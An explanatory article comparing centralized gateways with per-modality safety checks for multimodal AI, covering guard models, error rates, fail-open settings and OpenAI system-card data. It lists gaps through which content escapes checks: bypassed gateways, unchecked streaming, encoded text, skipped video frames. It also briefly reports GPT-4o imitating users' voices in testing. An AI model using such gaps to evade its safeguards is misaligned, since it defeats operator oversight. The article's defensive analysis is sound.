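# Centralized and distributed defences for multimodal AI systems

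## How multimodal AI systems are guarded

A multimodal AI system accepts or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Companies that run these systems put checks around the underlying model to stop content that their policies forbid from reaching or leaving it. These checks can be centralized, distributed or a mix of the two. In a centralized design, every request and response passes through one gateway service, which applies a single policy to everything. In a distributed design, each modality has its own defence, such as a text filter, an image classifier or an audio classifier, and different teams may build, tune and run these separately. The arrangement affects what the checks can catch, how long users wait, and what happens when a check breaks.

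### The path of a request

Suppose a user types "How do I open this without the key?", attaches a photo of a front door, and adds a voice note saying she has locked herself out. The model needs all three to give a sensible answer.

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most multimodal models follow. Developers start with a language model trained on text. For each other modality, they add an encoder, a neural network that converts raw pixels or sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), called tokens. A small connecting network then maps those vectors into the space that the language model already uses for pieces of words. The language model can then process a patch of a photo in the same way as a fragment of a sentence.

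The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one such model. A tokenizer splits the typed question into pieces from a vocabulary of 250,000, and a vision encoder processes the photo. The system resamples the voice note to 16,000 readings a second and turns it into a chart of 128 frequency channels over time. An audio encoder then converts the chart into one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, or about 62 tokens for ten seconds of speech. The tokens from all three inputs form a single sequence. A component called the Thinker uses this sequence to write a text answer, and another, the Talker, can produce the answer as speech. The model can also call tools, for instance to search the web, so its output may be an action as well as an answer.

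Alignment and fusion, two steps in this path, are recurring terms in the safety literature, including the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Alignment maps the different inputs into a shared representation space. Fusion combines the aligned inputs so that the model can reason over them together. After alignment, the door, the question and the voice note are in a common format but still separate, and their combined meaning emerges only with fusion.

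Different models fuse images and text at different layers. A language model is a stack of several dozen layers, each of which revises the representation of each token using other tokens in the sequence. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, tracked these revisions in six models that take images and text. Three were of the type described above, with a ready-made vision encoder attached to a language model. In these models, the text representations changed first, and the image representations changed little until later layers. The other three were trained end to end on images and text in one framework, and their image representations began to change much earlier. Zhu and Wu acknowledge that the two groups also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

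Some recent models have no separate encoders. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts sound into slices of 40 milliseconds and pictures into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, and feeds both to the language model after a single linear projection. Although nothing in this architecture keeps the modalities apart, Harwath and colleagues found that they largely do not mix in the early layers. When they gave the model the same recordings with different texts and images, its internal representation of the sound hardly changed through the first 12 of 48 layers (a similarity score well above 0.9, where 1 means identical). On 1,142 questions that each require both an image and a sound clip, processing each modality alone through the early layers and then merging them gave the same accuracy as processing them together from the start. In this model, a check on the earliest layers would therefore examine each modality more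 or less on its own.

### Where a check can sit

Some defences check a request before it reaches the model. They may examine its text, images, recordings, or all of these. Li and colleagues cite one defence in which a separate language model screens only the text of a prompt, not the image. Other defences at this stage alter the input instead of blocking it, for example by cleaning up an image that someone may have tampered with.

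Defences can also check the vectors that pass between the model's layers. One method in the same survey flags requests whose image and text representations are abnormally close together. Another compares the model's internal activity with the pattern associated with refusing a request. Such methods need access to the model's internals, so a service that only relays requests and responses cannot use them.

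An output check examines the answer before the user receives it, and can block the answer or have another model rewrite it. Some methods steer the model towards safer continuations while it is still choosing words.

Tool calls add further places where checks can run. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for running models and agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling tools), offers checks at four places: the user's input, the tool call an agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview in June 2026. If the locked-out user's assistant searches for a locksmith, the tool-call check can examine the search query and the tool-response check can examine the page that comes back. Operators have to switch on the checks at each place. A guardrail (Microsoft's word for a named set of controls) assigned to an agent fully replaces the guardrail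 of the underlying model. If an agent's guardrail covers violence only in the user's input and the final output, its tool calls won't be scanned for violence, whatever the model's own settings.

Other suppliers divide the path differently. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* has separate categories for documents that the system retrieves and for the course of a conversation over several turns. agentgateway (2026), which makes a gateway for agent traffic, uses eight points, from the start of an agent's session to its shutdown. Its gateway covers four of them directly from the network: before and after each model call and each tool call. Another component has to cover start-up, the first input, the assembled final output and shutdown.

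### Guard models and how to measure them

Many of these checks rely on a guard model, which is separate from the model it protects and judges whether content breaks a policy. *OmniGuard* (2025) defines the task in general terms. The guard takes an input in one or more modalities and a set of policy guidelines. It returns a label (safe or unsafe), any policy categories the input violates, and an explanation in ordinary language. Simpler guards return only a label or a score. OmniGuard is an omni-modal guard, meaning that it accepts text, images, audio and video, alone or together. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained an omni-modal guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni*.

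Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, distinguish three common ways to build a guard for text. The team works at Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, but the definitions do not depend on which product performs best. A model provider may offer moderation as a service that returns a risk score. A developer may train a small classifier that estimates the probability of harm. A large language model may also act as the judge, following written instructions on what to accept and reject. For the first two, the operator sets a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it.

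A guard can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own measure:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the guard lets through: harmful items passed, divided by all harmful items.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard blocks: harmless items blocked, divided by all harmless items.

If a guard uses a threshold, lowering it blocks more requests, both harmful and harmless, so the miss rate falls and the false positive rate rises. A miss rate is not very informative on its own, because a guard that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero.

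Researchers often report a single number instead, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags. (Recall is one minus the miss rate.) F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall pulls it down. It also depends on how much of the test material is harmful. A hypothetical guard with a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%, tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, would flag 400 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.84. On 1,000 requests of which only 50 are harmful, the same guard would flag 40 harmful items and 95 harmless ones, and its F1 would drop to 0.43. F1 scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same test set, or at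 least from sets with a similar mix. Some papers, including that of Kuamr and colleagues, report a weighted F1, which differs from the plain F1 of the harmful class because it averages the scores for the harmful and harmless classes, weighted by their size.

### Three choices in one phrase

Choosing between centralized and distributed defences involves at least three decisions: where to set the policy, where to enforce it, and what input to give each detector.

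Access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may use which resource, has names for these separate roles. In the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a policy decision point "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies". A policy enforcement point carries out those decisions when a request arrives, and a policy information point supplies the data needed to make them. The parts of an AI guard match these roles fairly well. Detectors supply information, such as a score for violence in a photo. One component compares the scores with the rules, and a component that may be on another machine blocks the request or passes it on.

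An organisation can centralize one of these jobs without centralizing the rest. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) announced a specification that lets a developer write the policy as a file that travels with the agent. Controls run at five checkpoints in the agent's workflow (input, language model, state, tool execution and output), whichever software framework the agent uses. A security team can thus set the policy once and have it enforced in many places. Foundry allows something similar through guardrail policies, which Microsoft says let an organisation mandate minimum controls.

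The table sets out five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides the policy | Where enforcement happens | What each detector reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway that sends each modality to its own detector | One central team or service | At the gateway | One modality |
| Gateway with an omni-modal guard | One central team or service | At the gateway | All parts together |
| Independent copies of an omni-modal guard, one beside each application | A central team, or each application's owner | At each application | All parts together |
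| One portable policy file, applied inside every agent | One central team | At several checkpoints in each agent | Whatever the attached detector accepts |
| Separate per-modality defences | The owner of each defence | At each defence | One modality |

A gateway that sends the typed question to a text classifier, the photo to an image classifier and the voice note to an audio classifier fully centralizes policy and enforcement. But because each classifier receives only part of the request, the system lacks joint reading, which means judging all parts of a request together in one decision. An omni-modal guard has joint reading wherever it runs. If an operator ran fifty independent copies of one on fifty machines, each copy would process whole requests, even though no single machine would handle all the traffic. The term "gateway" refers to a position on the request's path, so several identical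 machines can serve as one gateway.

### Coherence across modalities

One of the two parts of cross-modal coherence is that a defence gives the same content the same verdict in any modality. A guard that blocks a typed threat should also block that threat in a photo of a handwritten note or a recording of someone reading it aloud.

The other is that the verdict on a combination depends on its combined meaning. If the typed question and the photo of the door stay the same, but the speaker in the voice note now mentions that the owners are away until Sunday, each part is still unremarkable by itself, but together they become a request for help with a burglary. Combined meaning can also make a request look less suspicious. A cautious text filter might flag the typed question, but the original voice note explains it.

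Treating all modalities equally and assessing them in combination are separate properties, and a defence can have just one of them. Three matched classifiers, one each for text, images and sound, could give the same verdict on a threat in any of the three without ever assessing a combination. An omni-modal guard could assess every request as a whole and still apply a looser standard to speech than to writing.

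### Failing open and failing closed

Any check can become unavailable if the guard model crashes, the network drops the call, or the verdict takes too long. The system then either refuses the request (failing closed) or lets it through unchecked (failing open).

MuleSoft's gateway software can send prompts and responses to Amazon's moderation service, and operators can choose what happens when that service doesn't respond. The gateway waits up to five seconds by default, and an operator can set the limit anywhere from one second to thirty. If the call fails or times out, the gateway rejects the request with an error code, unless the operator has turned on the "Fail Open" option, which lets the traffic through unmoderated.

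A system can respond differently to a violation than to a fault in the check itself. TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, offers three modes for handling these cases. "Enforce" blocks traffic in both. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets traffic through when the guardrail has a fault. "Audit" only logs what it finds. TrueFoundry describes letting traffic through during a fault as graceful degradation. *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in the security organisation MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options.

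## The case for a single gateway

Without a gateway, each team in a company connects its own application to a model vendor, holds the vendor's access key, and chooses what to log and what to block. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works for one team and one model but not for thousands of engineers and several vendors. Keys multiply, nobody can reliably trace a call to the person who authorized it, and every application protects data differently. The researchers built a gateway for AI traffic at the payments company PayPal, where they work. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

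*Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* (Liao), from Cloudflare, which sells a gateway, adds that AI companies build different safety features into their models because their philosophies, risk tolerance and legal obligations differ. An application that switches vendors therefore gets a different safety standard. A gateway in front of all the vendors can apply the same standard whichever model is used.

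Supporters of a single gateway claim four advantages: one policy change reaches every application, every request gets checked, one log covers all the traffic, and one component receives all the parts of a request together. Buying a gateway doesn't guarantee any of these. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) defines an AI gateway as middleware between an application and a model provider that handles routing, limits, logging and caching. A product can fit this definition without inspecting content.

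### From request to response

Suppose the locked-out user's assistant runs behind a gateway. Her typed question, photo and voice note go to the gateway, which must first identify the caller. At PayPal, an application identifies itself with an internal credential that is valid only at the gateway. The gateway then looks up the requested model and checks whether the caller may use it. If so, the gateway obtains the vendor's key itself and never passes it to the application.

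Next, the gateway has to find the text, images and audio inside the request. Vendors package these differently, so the gateway has to parse each vendor's format before it can send anything to a detector. It may also have to convert the request from the application's format to the one the chosen model accepts.

The gateway then selects a policy. In Model Armor, Google's guardrail service, a policy is a template, a set of filters that each have a confidence threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that a "High" threshold flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything with a slight indication of one. Google recommends separate templates for prompts and responses, since a prompt may contain an attempt to manipulate the model and a response may leak private data.

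Once the policy is chosen, the gateway calls the detectors. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail service for Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running models from several companies, evaluates an input against all the configured policies in parallel to save time. Cloudflare's gateway sends text to Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* lists 13 categories of hazard that this model covers, from violent crime to elections. A second, smaller model looks for prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions).

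The operator decides in advance how the gateway responds to each verdict. Cloudflare's customers set each category to ignore, flag or block. In an example from Liao, a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data without detection. Llama Guard marks the prompt as unsafe under "Non-Violent Crimes", and the gateway returns an error without sending anything to OpenAI, so the customer pays for no tokens. PayPal's gateway can also redact personal data or replace it with placeholders that it can later convert back to the original data.

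If the request passes, the gateway forwards it and then checks the answer in much the same way. Bedrock can deliver the answer unchanged, mask sensitive details or replace it entirely with a prepared message. Finally, the gateway logs the exchange. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* summarizes the process as intercepting interactions, inspecting their content and applying actions.

### Separating decisions from enforcement

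The policy decision point and policy enforcement point introduced earlier are part of a wider model of network security. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, divides the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine grants, denies or revokes access and logs the decision. The administrator carries out the decision by sending instructions to an enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection. These instructions travel over a separate channel from the data.

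Guardrail services often follow this division. When Model Armor finds a violation in blocking mode, it returns a verdict, and the service that called it must do the blocking. Google's documentation calls that service a policy enforcement point, which is NIST's term. Bifrost, a gateway that works with Model Armor, describes the same split, in which Google holds the template and Bifrost controls when to call it and then blocks or rewrites the traffic. A company could therefore send every prompt to a central guardrail service and still deliver forbidden content if its applications ignored the verdicts.

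NIST's model is a stronger argument for central policy than for a single checkpoint. NIST describes older security policies as largely static rules that organizations enforced at large "choke points", and recommends moving decisions and enforcement closer to each resource. For a company that uses several cloud providers, it suggests putting an enforcement point at every application and data source and hosting the policy engine in any of those clouds or with another provider.

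A checkpoint can't apply policy to anything that happens beyond it. NIST compares this to an airport, where everyone past the security check counts as trusted in the terminal. An AI gateway has the same limit. If a vendor's model runs a web search on the vendor's servers, the pages it finds enter the model's input without passing through the customer's gateway.

NIST also lists the threats that come with relying on a single decision point. An administrator who can edit the rules can disrupt the whole organization through an unapproved change or a mistake. A compromised policy administrator could allow access that the rules forbid. NIST recommends monitoring these components and logging and auditing every change to their configuration. Attackers or a hosting fault could also take the decision point offline, which would affect everything behind it.

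Other threats on the list concern the information available to the decision point. An attacker with a valid stolen credential can still reach whatever that account may use. Network inspection tools may be unable to read some traffic, possibly most of it. An intruder can learn from stored traffic and policies which accounts are worth attacking. Proprietary data formats can tie an organization to one supplier, even after that supplier has had a security failure. Where software agents administer the system, an attacker might trick one into granting extra access. NIST notes that denial of service and supplier lock-in are not unique to this architecture, so these two threats alone do not favour distributed defences.

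### One policy change for every application

PayPal had hundreds of AI applications in production before it introduced its gateway, and its engineers ruled out any plan that required every team to update its code. Administrators now change a rule in one place, and the system publishes it in a versioned set that the gateway enforces. Google's floor settings similarly define minimum requirements for every Model Armor template in a project, so a team can tighten its own template but not drop below the minimum.

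Central updates can improve the detectors as well as the rules. AWS periodically updates the models behind Bedrock's guardrails to address new attacks, and customers receive the changes automatically. A company that ran its own classifiers in fifty applications would have to update fifty installations.

A mistake in a central gateway can also affect every system that relies on it. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that one malformed guardrail identifier in an organization-wide policy will make every Bedrock call across the target organization fail. An automatic detector update can also change which requests get through, even if the customer has changed nothing, and AWS recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails.

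Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles for security. One of them, least common mechanism, is that designers should minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a library that each user can replace over a shared procedure, because users could then avoid harm from a mistake in the library. They added that their principles were warnings rather than absolute rules, and that a design that breaks one needs careful review.

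PayPal has safeguards against this risk. If a new set of policies fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last good version. A rule that loads correctly can still have bad effects, so PayPal first runs new budgets in "shadow mode", in which the gateway records what they would have done without enforcing them. These precautions make central updates safer but slower, and the delay matters when an update is a response to an attack already under way.

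A company can also set a single policy without a single gateway by using a portable policy file, like the one Microsoft announced. But an agent that still has last month's file will enforce last month's rules. If quick and complete updates are the main concern, the gateway is the better choice.

### Complete mediation and ways round the gateway

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is the classic statement of the second advantage: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They considered it the main foundation of a protection system. It applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Under the principle, designers should also be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier decision, because the caller's authority may have changed. PayPal's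 gateway, for instance, discards a stored vendor credential as soon as the vendor rejects it.

A gateway meets this standard only if no application can bypass it. A developer who still has a vendor's key can send a request straight to the vendor, and the gateway will have no record of it. PayPal therefore keeps vendor keys out of its applications, because a vendor would reject a direct request made with only an internal credential.

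Another answer is to make the model service reject unchecked calls. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that administrators can add to a user's or application's permissions. Bedrock then rejects any model call that does not carry the required guardrail. *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes an automated audit for this setting. The audit fails any permission policy that allows Bedrock model calls without the condition, and Datadog warns that callers could otherwise bypass the guardrails.

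Unlike a gateway, refusal at the model service works whatever route the call takes. But the condition protects only Bedrock, so it doesn't stop an employee from pasting the same material into another company's chatbot from a personal account. A company that wants complete mediation has to block such routes by other means, or accept that its gateway covers only the traffic the company knows about.

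Tool calls are another route that a model gateway may miss. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes a gateway as the "single enforcement point" for traffic over MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It argues that this moves the burden of security from individual users to central administrators, and acknowledges that the gateway may add delay and complexity and become a single point of failure. PayPal runs one system that governs which models an application may call and another that governs which tools it may reach. So even a company committed to central control may have more than one gateway, and an investigator may need records from each.

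Requests can also pass through a gateway without a full check. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, when the gateway cannot identify a model, it checks the prompt but lets the response through unchecked. Streaming, in which the user receives an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, creates another exception. One of Cloudflare's two interfaces checks a streamed answer and logs the result, but delivers the answer even if it fails the check. The other holds the answer back until it is complete and has passed the check, so the user loses the benefit of streaming. Portkey, another gateway vendor, runs guardrails only on request types from which its software can extract text. PayPal applies its check for personal and payment data only to uses that require it.

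Complete mediation guarantees that a filter examines every request, but it doesn't make the filter more accurate. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to deny requests by default and list what to permit, because a mistake in such a system tends to block a legitimate request, which someone soon notices. PayPal's list of approved models works this way. Most content filters instead permit everything they do not recognize as harmful. When such a filter makes a mistake, harmful content gets through, and in normal use nobody may notice.

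### One log for audits and incidents

When a harmful answer reaches a user, investigators need to know what the user sent, which checks ran and what they returned. If each detector keeps its own records, someone has to match them by time or user. Cloudflare's gateway attaches the original request's ID to each call to the guard model, so an operator can retrieve the request together with its safety evaluations. PayPal designed its gateway to produce one usage record for every governed request, including the caller and the cost.

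The log is also useful before anything goes wrong. Google recommends that customers first run Model Armor in a mode that records violations without blocking them. They can then see how many legitimate requests a proposed policy would have stopped, and adjust the thresholds before enforcing the policy.

How much an investigator can learn depends on what the operator kept. Model Armor discards all content after analysis unless the customer turns on logging. The PayPal service that measures traffic works from copies of requests and responses but does not store their content. A record of only the caller, model and cost is enough for billing or for identifying an account to suspend, but not for finding out what was in a photo.

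Keeping the photos and recordings would solve that problem, but the log would then hold private material from every application in one place. NIST's warning about stored traffic applies directly to such an archive. A single log clearly helps investigators, but the detail that makes it useful to them also makes it more valuable to an intruder.

### What the gateway inspects and what the model receives

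The remaining advantage is specific to multimodal systems. A gateway receives the question, photo and voice note together, so it can pass all three to one detector that reads them jointly. Detecting the burglary request described earlier would require this.

Existing services do not always use this opportunity. Model Armor does not accept prompts that combine text and an image, and it does not support audio. An application would have to submit the question and the photo separately, and leave out the voice note. Model Armor also examines each prompt and response without any record of earlier turns in the conversation. AWS's Bedrock guardrail service is more flexible and accepts a list of text and image blocks in one call. Joint reading requires sending both together, but this does not guarantee it, since the service could still pass each block to a different detector.

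Even a text-only request can lose its combined meaning. Cloudflare's gateway splits long prompts into chunks and evaluates each in a separate call to the guard model. If a passage is harmful only when read with something several pages earlier, the guard model may never process the two together, although the model it protects will.

Developers sometimes narrow the inspection on purpose. In a system that looks up documents to answer a question, AWS lets them mark only the user's words for evaluation and leave out the system's instructions, the search results and the conversation history. Skipping instructions that the developer wrote carries little risk, but skipping search results carries more, because they may come from strangers and the model still receives them.

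Other gaps arise from format and timing. Model Armor does not decode encoded or encrypted text. When an image model returns a link to a picture, Cloudflare's gateway checks the text of the link but does not fetch the picture. During live voice calls, PayPal's gateway forwards each fragment of audio as it arrives, so a detector that needed a complete sentence could not flag it before the model had received most of it.

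Without precautions, converting a request between formats could also lead a detector to approve one version while the model acts on another. PayPal's gateway makes its access decisions before translating the request into the vendor's format, so the model receives a different version from the one the gateway approved. As precautions, the engineers designed their direct conversion paths to preserve the client's content, and the gateway counts the fields it could not classify.

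Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, a gateway would reject any part of a request that it could not decode or had no detector for. The locked-out user would then get an error when she attached her voice note, and the company would have to either add an audio detector or do without voice messages. If the gateway instead forwarded the note unchecked, the company could keep voice messages without adding a detector, but the gateway would no longer check every request.

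## The case for a separate defence for each modality

The locked-out user's voice note exposes a coverage gap, in which the model accepts a modality that no detector can process. Supporters of per-modality defences would start by building the missing detector. They argue that speech, pictures and video carry different risks and need different detection methods, so each should have its own defence, which one team can tune, update or replace without changing the others.

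OpenAI has built much of its product safety around separate defences for each modality. Its voice, image and video services each have their own checks, and it has sometimes set a stricter policy for one medium than for another. OpenAI does not present this as an argument against central guards, and some of these services also use a guard model that examines text and images together.

### How each pipeline works and what it loses

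Text can go straight to a classifier, but operators often convert the other modalities first so they can reuse a good text or image classifier they already have.

For speech, a recognition system writes a transcript and a text classifier checks it. Zhu and colleagues, who built their omni-modal guard partly to avoid this step, object that a transcript omits hostile tone, urgency and background sound. "Nice house you have there" has the same transcript whether it is a compliment or a threat. If a burglar alarm is ringing while the locked-out user speaks, the text classifier cannot detect it. An operator can add an acoustic classifier, which works on the sound itself, but it will detect only the kinds of sound its developers trained it to recognize.

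How much this loss matters depends on the model behind the filter. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, the original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and turn the reply into speech. This process lost information between models, but a text filter could at least check the same words that the language model received. Later versions process the sound directly, so the model can respond to a tone or a noise that never reaches a transcript-based filter.

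Systems usually check an image with a visual classifier, which scores it for categories such as nudity or violence, and with text recognition, which extracts any words and passes them to a text classifier. Extracting the words loses the layout. In a screenshot of a chat, the position of each message shows who wrote it, but text recognition may return all the messages as one block. If a poster shows an insult crossed out, text recognition could return just the insult. The visual classifier still receives the layout, but it may not be able to read the words.

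For video, the usual method is to take frames at intervals, run an image classifier on each, and send the soundtrack through the speech pipeline. This misses anything visible only between sampled frames. If the system takes one frame every two seconds, an event that lasts half a second has a one-in-four chance of being captured. The order of events can also be lost. Someone locking a door and someone unlocking it may produce the same frames in reverse, and a system that scores each frame separately and then combines the scores cannot tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues point out that some harmful videos, such as step-by-step instructions for a dangerous device, contain no single frame that breaks a policy. Specialist video models follow motion, but most look for particular physical events, such as fights and explosions, and cannot apply a detailed content policy.

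### The checks in OpenAI's products

OpenAI describes its checks in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The table draws on four of them: the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026).

| Service | What the checks examine | Measures specific to the medium |
|---|---|---|
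| GPT-4o voice | Transcripts of the user's speech and of the answer | Voice classifier and music filters on the generated sound |
| Sora 2 video | Prompts, video frames, speech transcripts, written scene descriptions, comments | Multimodal monitor on the finished video |
| GPT-Live voice | Input and output, throughout the call | Spoken safety messages; power to end the call |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Prompts, input images, the two together, the finished image | Image version of the biological-risk policy |

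The voice classifier in GPT-4o dealt with a risk that has no equivalent in text. The model was supposed to speak only in preset voices, but in rare cases during testing it imitated the user. The classifier compared the output with the chosen voice while the model was speaking, and blocked the output if the two didn't match. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. It also cut off some non-English conversations unnecessarily. GPT-4o relied on OpenAI's existing text moderation model for forbidden words. OpenAI acknowledged that the text of an answer does not capture background noises or sound effects in the generated audio.

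GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, so a filter may not have a finished turn to examine. Its checks run during the conversation and can steer or interrupt an answer, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI designed them to be on par with its protections for text, but does not specify whether they work on the sound or on a transcript. A transcript would leave out much of the evidence for some of the risks that its testers explored, including childlike voices, impersonation and altered audio.

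Sora 2 also checked written descriptions of each scene. A description can restore some of the order of events that separate frames don't show, if the system writing it follows the action. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.

The image service has moved towards analysing text and images together. Its April 2026 version already had a multimodal monitor that checked text and images. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the prompt and the input image to catch malicious edits. The instruction "make him look drunk" is harmless for a cartoon character but may not be for a photo of a real politician, and a text classifier alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

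### Detectors suited to the signal

Detection of child sexual abuse material gives the strongest support for specialist tools. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes the company's use of hash matching, which compares a file's computed fingerprint with those of known material. To detect new material, the company uses a classifier from Thorn, which makes child-safety technology. The tools differ by medium. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to Meta's PDQ for images and YouTube's CSAI Match for videos.

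Few companies could build such a classifier themselves, because the training material is illegal to possess. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material, and adds that suppliers in such a small market have little incentive to publish rigorous evidence of how well their products work. A company that needs a specialist detector may therefore have trouble finding out how good it is.

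Specialist detectors can also be more accurate on their own modality, and on one video test a specialist outscored Zhu and colleagues' omni-modal guard. These arguments favour specialist detectors, but they don't require separate policies or separate enforcement, because a central gateway can call a fingerprint matcher or a voice classifier as easily as an application can.

### Separate updates, contained faults and lighter checks

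A separate defence lets a team respond to a new risk in one medium without changing the others. For example, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that an expert found the model's pictures accurate enough, in limited cases, that they might help a novice with a biological threat. OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its existing biological-risk policy and tested the image monitor on 772 pictures in that category. It reported detection rates comparable to those of its text systems.

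Five months later, Images 2.5 changed the image checks again. On a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, it let through an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts with its more detailed model and 1.41% with its faster one, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the update made users safer. Other services follow their own schedules. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists cards for Images 2.6, GPT-Live-1.1 and an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material.

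Separate defences can also limit the damage from a mistake. If a faulty update makes the image classifier reject every photo, users can still send text and voice messages. If a single guard handled all three, the same mistake could block them all. However, pipelines that look separate may share parts. OpenAI moderated transcripts from GPT-4o's voice service with the same model it used for typed text, so a fault in that model could weaken both defences.

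The last advantage is that plain text doesn't have to pass through a model built for sound and video. How much computation this saves depends on the models. Zhu and colleagues' smaller omni-modal guard has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates how much computation a model needs. Llama Guard 3 8B, which Cloudflare's gateway uses for text, has 8 billion. A text-only guard is therefore not necessarily lighter, although the omni-modal guard uses extra computation to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

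### Combining the verdicts

The system has to combine the results from several detectors into one decision about each request. The simplest rule is to block the request if any detector flags it. A majority vote would work badly, because if only the photo contains forbidden content, the text and audio detectors would find nothing to flag and would outvote the image detector.

OpenAI measured the benefit of the simple rule for Images 2.0. It generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its policies, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke them. The check on the images caught 598 of these (87.3%), and the check on the prompts caught 529 (77.2%). At least one check caught 658 (96.1%), leaving 27 undetected. In the service's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image, at least one check caught a smaller share of the forbidden images (87.5%).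 That mode also produced far fewer forbidden images (6.7% of all images, against 22.0%), because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

Those figures cover only harmful images. The cost of the rule falls on harmless requests, since each additional detector is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a system has one detector for each of the four modalities. Each has a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. A harmless request that uses all four modalities gets through only if all four detectors pass it, so the share that the system blocks is

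1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.039

or about 3.9%. For detectors with different false positive rates *f*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)(1 − *f*₄). A harmless request that contains only text still faces a rate of 1%, so the extra cost falls on people who use several modalities at once. If the answer also uses all four and goes through a similar set of checks, there are eight chances of a false alarm, and the system disrupts about 7.7% of harmless exchanges.

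The combined error rate depends on how much the detectors' errors overlap. If all four detectors made mistakes on exactly the same requests, the combined rate would stay at 1%, and if they never made mistakes on the same request, it would be 4%. If the errors were independent, each detector would need a rate of about 0.25% to bring the combined rate down to 1%. Operators usually achieve this by raising the thresholds, which also lets more harmful content through.

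False positive rates vary by type of harm. In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's full set of output checks wrongly blocked 0.9% of harmless content in the extremism and hate category and 5.4% in the self-harm category. Small differences add up in a large service. Users of OpenAI's image tools create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Wrongly blocking 1% of them would affect 40 million images a week.

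A weighted score is less blunt. The system multiplies each detector's score by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose three detectors have equal weights and the system blocks any request whose average score is above 0.5. If each detector returns 0.6, the system blocks the request, even though no single score would reach a per-detector threshold of 0.7. But if the photo scores 0.95 and the text and voice note score 0.05 each, the average is 0.35, and the system lets through a photo that is almost certainly forbidden. An operator can prevent this by also blocking any request that gets a very high score from a single detector, which partly restores the simple rule.

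Weighting also requires comparable scores. A score of 0.7 may correspond to different probabilities of harm in an image classifier and an audio classifier, and retraining either one can change the relation. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a score for each category of harm and identifies whether text or an image triggered it. The model accepts only text and images, so a developer who wanted to include sound in the total would need another detector and would have to work out how the two scales compare.

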